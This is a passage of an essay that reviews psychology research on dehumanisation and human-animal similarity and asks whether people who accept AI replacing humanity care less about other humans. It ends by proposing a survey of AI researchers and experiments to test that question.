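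Psychologists usually look for a milder kind of dehumanisation than name-calling. One method is to ask which emotions the members of a group feel. Most people think that animals can be happy or afraid but that only humans feel remorse or compassion. When people attribute more of these "human" emotions to their own group than to another, psychologists count that as dehumanisation. People do this with unpleasant emotions such as guilt as well as admirable ones, so favouritism alone doesn't explain it.

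Such perceptions can have serious effects. In a 1975 experiment that Costello describes, people asked to give electric shocks to others chose stronger shocks when researchers had described those others in dehumanising terms. A 2005 study of American prisons found that executioners were more likely than guards or support staff to think of prisoners as less than human. In that case it's less clear whether the attitude or the job came first, since executioners have a strong motive to stop seeing prisoners as people. On Jan Kulveit's account, people who build dangerous AI similarly have a motive to welcome what it might do.

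Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, first measured people's existing beliefs. Those who thought animals and humans were fairly similar saw immigrants as more fully human and liked them more. But those who scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone wants some groups to rank above others, were especially likely to reject the similarity. So a preference for hierarchy might explain both the negative views of immigrants and the belief that animals are very different from humans, without either causing the other.

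To get around this problem, the researchers ran their experiment on how people see immigrants after reading about animals. Costello's *Re-huminization* describes what appears to be the same experiment. She randomly assigned people to a neutral control condition or to one of four editorials, which argued that animals are similar to humans, that humans are similar to animals, that animals are inferior to humans, or that humans are superior to animals. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups probably came from the reading.

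The helpful editorial, which presented animals as closer to humans, had some effect even on people who strongly favour hierarchy. Its readers felt more empathy for immigrants and were more inclined to see immigrants and Canadians as members of one group. That is encouraging, but warmer feelings towards immigrants may not change how people act, for example whether they hire them.

Costello later studied White children aged six to ten. They attributed fewer uniquely human qualities to a Black child than to a White child, and those who saw a wider gap between humans and animals tended to be more prejudiced. Children also tended to see a wider gap if their parents were more in favour of hierarchy. These links remained after she controlled for the parents' own prejudice, authoritarian parenting, and the child's age, sex and social understanding. She fitted a statistical model in which belief in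 the gap leads to dehumanisation, which leads to prejudice. The results are compatible with that model but don't establish the order of causes. A child who has learned to dislike Black children might also come to rank people as higher and lower, and then extend that ranking to animals.

Costello also showed some of the children a video that stressed how similar humans and animals are. According to Faunalytics' *Explaining Dehumanization Among Children*, a summary written for animal advocates, the video changed the children's attitudes towards humans as well as animals. Costello's abstract reports only that the children afterwards saw a narrower gap between humans and animals.

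When Costello asked ordinary people, they strongly rejected the idea that the gap between humans and animals causes dehumanisation, although their own belief in the gap predicted how much they dehumanised others. They could be wrong, as people often are about their own motives. Hodson still supports the idea, and Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, urge other psychologists to take it up.

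Other psychologists have found similar results. In the United States, Eastern Europe, Israel and a number of Muslim countries, Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues (2022) found that people who doubted that humans developed from other animals tended to be more prejudiced against outsiders. Seeing oneself as similar to animals explained part of the link, even when the researchers accounted for religion and politics. But belief in evolution is a loose measure of what people think about human uniqueness. The Catholic Church, for example, accepts that the human body evolved and also teaches that every human being has a God-given dignity.

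Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) measured speciesism more directly, by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as that animals always count for less than humans. People who agreed tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. This makes it harder to claim that people who put humans first are usually kinder to all humans. *Solidarity with Animals* predicted the same pattern, on the grounds that someone who feels connected to animals probably has a broad sense of connection that includes human strangers.

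All of these are tendencies with many exceptions. Psychologists express the strength of a link as a correlation, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. They would usually consider 0.3 a good result for two attitudes, though one attitude would then account for only 9% of the variation in the other (0.3 squared is 0.09). Even with a correlation of 0.3, many people who think humans are special would be generous to immigrants, and many vegans would not.

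### Evidence on the other side

Concern for other beings doesn't always extend to people. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) compared how much moral worth people gave to animals and ecosystems with how much they gave to humans from stigmatised groups. They called people who gave more to nature "tree-huggers" and people who gave more to those humans "human-lovers". The two types had about the same total concern, but differed in how much of a mind they thought animals and humans have.

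This is closer to what critics fear about successionists. Someone could be deeply moved by a chatbot's possible suffering and still walk past a homeless man on the way to work. The study can't show how often that happens, because none of the things people had to value was an AI.

In "AI-Induced Dehumanization", Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when a machine seems to have social and emotional abilities, people credit it with something like a human mind. They then judge actual humans to be slightly less human and become more willing to treat workers badly. For example, a customer who has spent the morning with a charming virtual assistant may more easily forget that a waitress is tired.

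This seems to contradict Costello and Hodson, who found that people saw immigrants as *more* human after reading an editorial that presented animals as more like humans. One possible explanation is that the editorial improved readers' view of animals without changing their view of humans, whereas Kim and McGill's experiments led readers to see humans as more like machines. If so, what matters is whether people raise their view of other beings or lower their view of humans. People who say that AIs might have feelings worth protecting are raising their view of AIs, while people who call humanity a bootloader are lowering their view of humans.

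The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes comparing people to animals, which denies them refinement and self-control, from comparing them to machines, which denies them warmth and depth. Costello's research deals with the comparison to animals, so its findings may not apply to those who think of people as outdated hardware.

Kim and McGill also found that the effect weakened when the machine had abilities no human could have, and when it seemed clever but unemotional. Most successionists expect AIs to far surpass us, so they might see AIs as too different from humans to change their view of other people at all.

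Some evidence also suggests that a sharp line between humans and machines can bring people together. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) reminded people that robots were taking over human jobs. Afterwards people were less prejudiced against other races and religions, apparently because thinking about robots made them notice how much all humans have in common. If that is right, the thought that "we are all human" helps reduce prejudice, and people who no longer think being human matters might lose that benefit. But the experiment relied on making robots look like outsiders, which wouldn't be a good habit to encourage if robots turned out to have feelings.

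Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that dehumanisation explains much cruelty. The philosopher Kate Manne has argued that people often hurt others *because* they see them as human. Nazi propaganda called Jews rats, but it also accused them of greed, spite and plotting, which are human faults. If she is right, a successionist who thinks less of humanity in general may not be more dangerous to the people he meets, because he might be too uninterested in them to hate them.

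### Why this evidence doesn't carry over to successionists

None of these studies tested people who believe that AI should replace humanity. Most measured attitudes toward animals, and thinking that animals resemble us is very different from wanting humanity to be replaced.

The biggest difference concerns hierarchy. In Costello and Hodson's research, people who saw humans and animals as similar tended to dislike any ranking of groups. A successionist who admires superior intelligence still ranks groups, but puts AI above humans and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. He might then have more in common with the people in those studies who scored high on social dominance than with those who saw humans and animals as similar, even though he and the second group would both say that humans aren't special.

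Findings about the public also may not apply to a small and unusual group such as AI developers, whose members may hold the same view for different reasons. Suppose that 1,000 members of the public deny that humans are special, 900 because they love animals and 100 because they think people are stupid. On average, the group will look kind. Now suppose that 50 AI developers also deny it, but only 5 love animals and 45 think people are stupid. On average, they will look much less kind, even though they gave the same answer. These numbers are invented, and the real developers might be the kinder group, but we don't know because the studies didn't survey them.

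People's feelings also don't reliably predict what they do at work. An engineer who is kind to his colleagues and gives a tenth of his salary to charity may still help release a dangerous system because his employer is in a race and he has persuaded himself that somebody else would release it anyway. A misanthrope on the same team might insist on more testing out of professional pride. If Lanier is right that the few people who hold these views have great influence, the characters of a dozen executives would matter more than an average over thousands of researchers.

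### A study that could help

A good study would start by surveying AI researchers. A 2023 survey of them got 2,778 replies, so it is possible to reach many of them. The new survey would need separate questions about whether AI may replace humanity, whether humans should merge with it, whether AI should govern, and whether humans and AIs should live side by side. Otherwise it might group together people with different views, such as Scott Alexander and Nick Land.

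Researchers would also have to ask people why they gave their answers. Someone who accepts AI replacing humanity because they care about the welfare of digital minds may be very different from someone who accepts it because they are sick of people.

Some researchers would hide an opinion this unpopular, so the survey could include a check. Half of the researchers would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.05, about 5% of the second group must have agreed with the extra one. Comparing that figure with the share who agreed when asked directly would show whether people were lying, but it can't show whether those who agreed are unkind, because this method doesn't reveal who they are.

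Watching people make choices would measure their concern for others better than asking if they are nice. Respondents could each receive $100 and choose how much to give to strangers in need. The survey could ask whether a government may force 10,000 farmers off their land to build a data centre that would speed up AI by a year. It should also ask about people whom the researchers might look down on, such as those with intellectual disabilities, because a belief in ranking people by intelligence would harm them most.

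The number of successionists would limit what the survey could detect. If 5% of the 2,778 researchers were successionists, there would be about 139, and comparing them with the others would give an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If only 1% were successionists, there would be about 28, and the survey could miss any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Finding no difference would then be much weaker evidence that successionists care as much about other people as the rest do.

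A survey still couldn't show whether the belief makes people callous or callous people adopt the belief. Researchers could test this by copying Costello's method and randomly assigning members of the public different essays. One essay might argue that AIs could have feelings like ours, another that humans are only machines, and another that AI should replace us, while a control group would read about something unrelated. A week later, the researchers would watch how everyone treated a stranger. They could also follow new employees at AI companies for several years to see whether those who came to favour succession already cared less about others beforehand or began to care less afterwards.

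The most powerful executives would probably decline to take part, and there are too few of them for statistics to help much. The best evidence about them is how they have acted when protecting people conflicted with their own interests, for example, whether they delayed a profitable product after learning that it was hurting customers.
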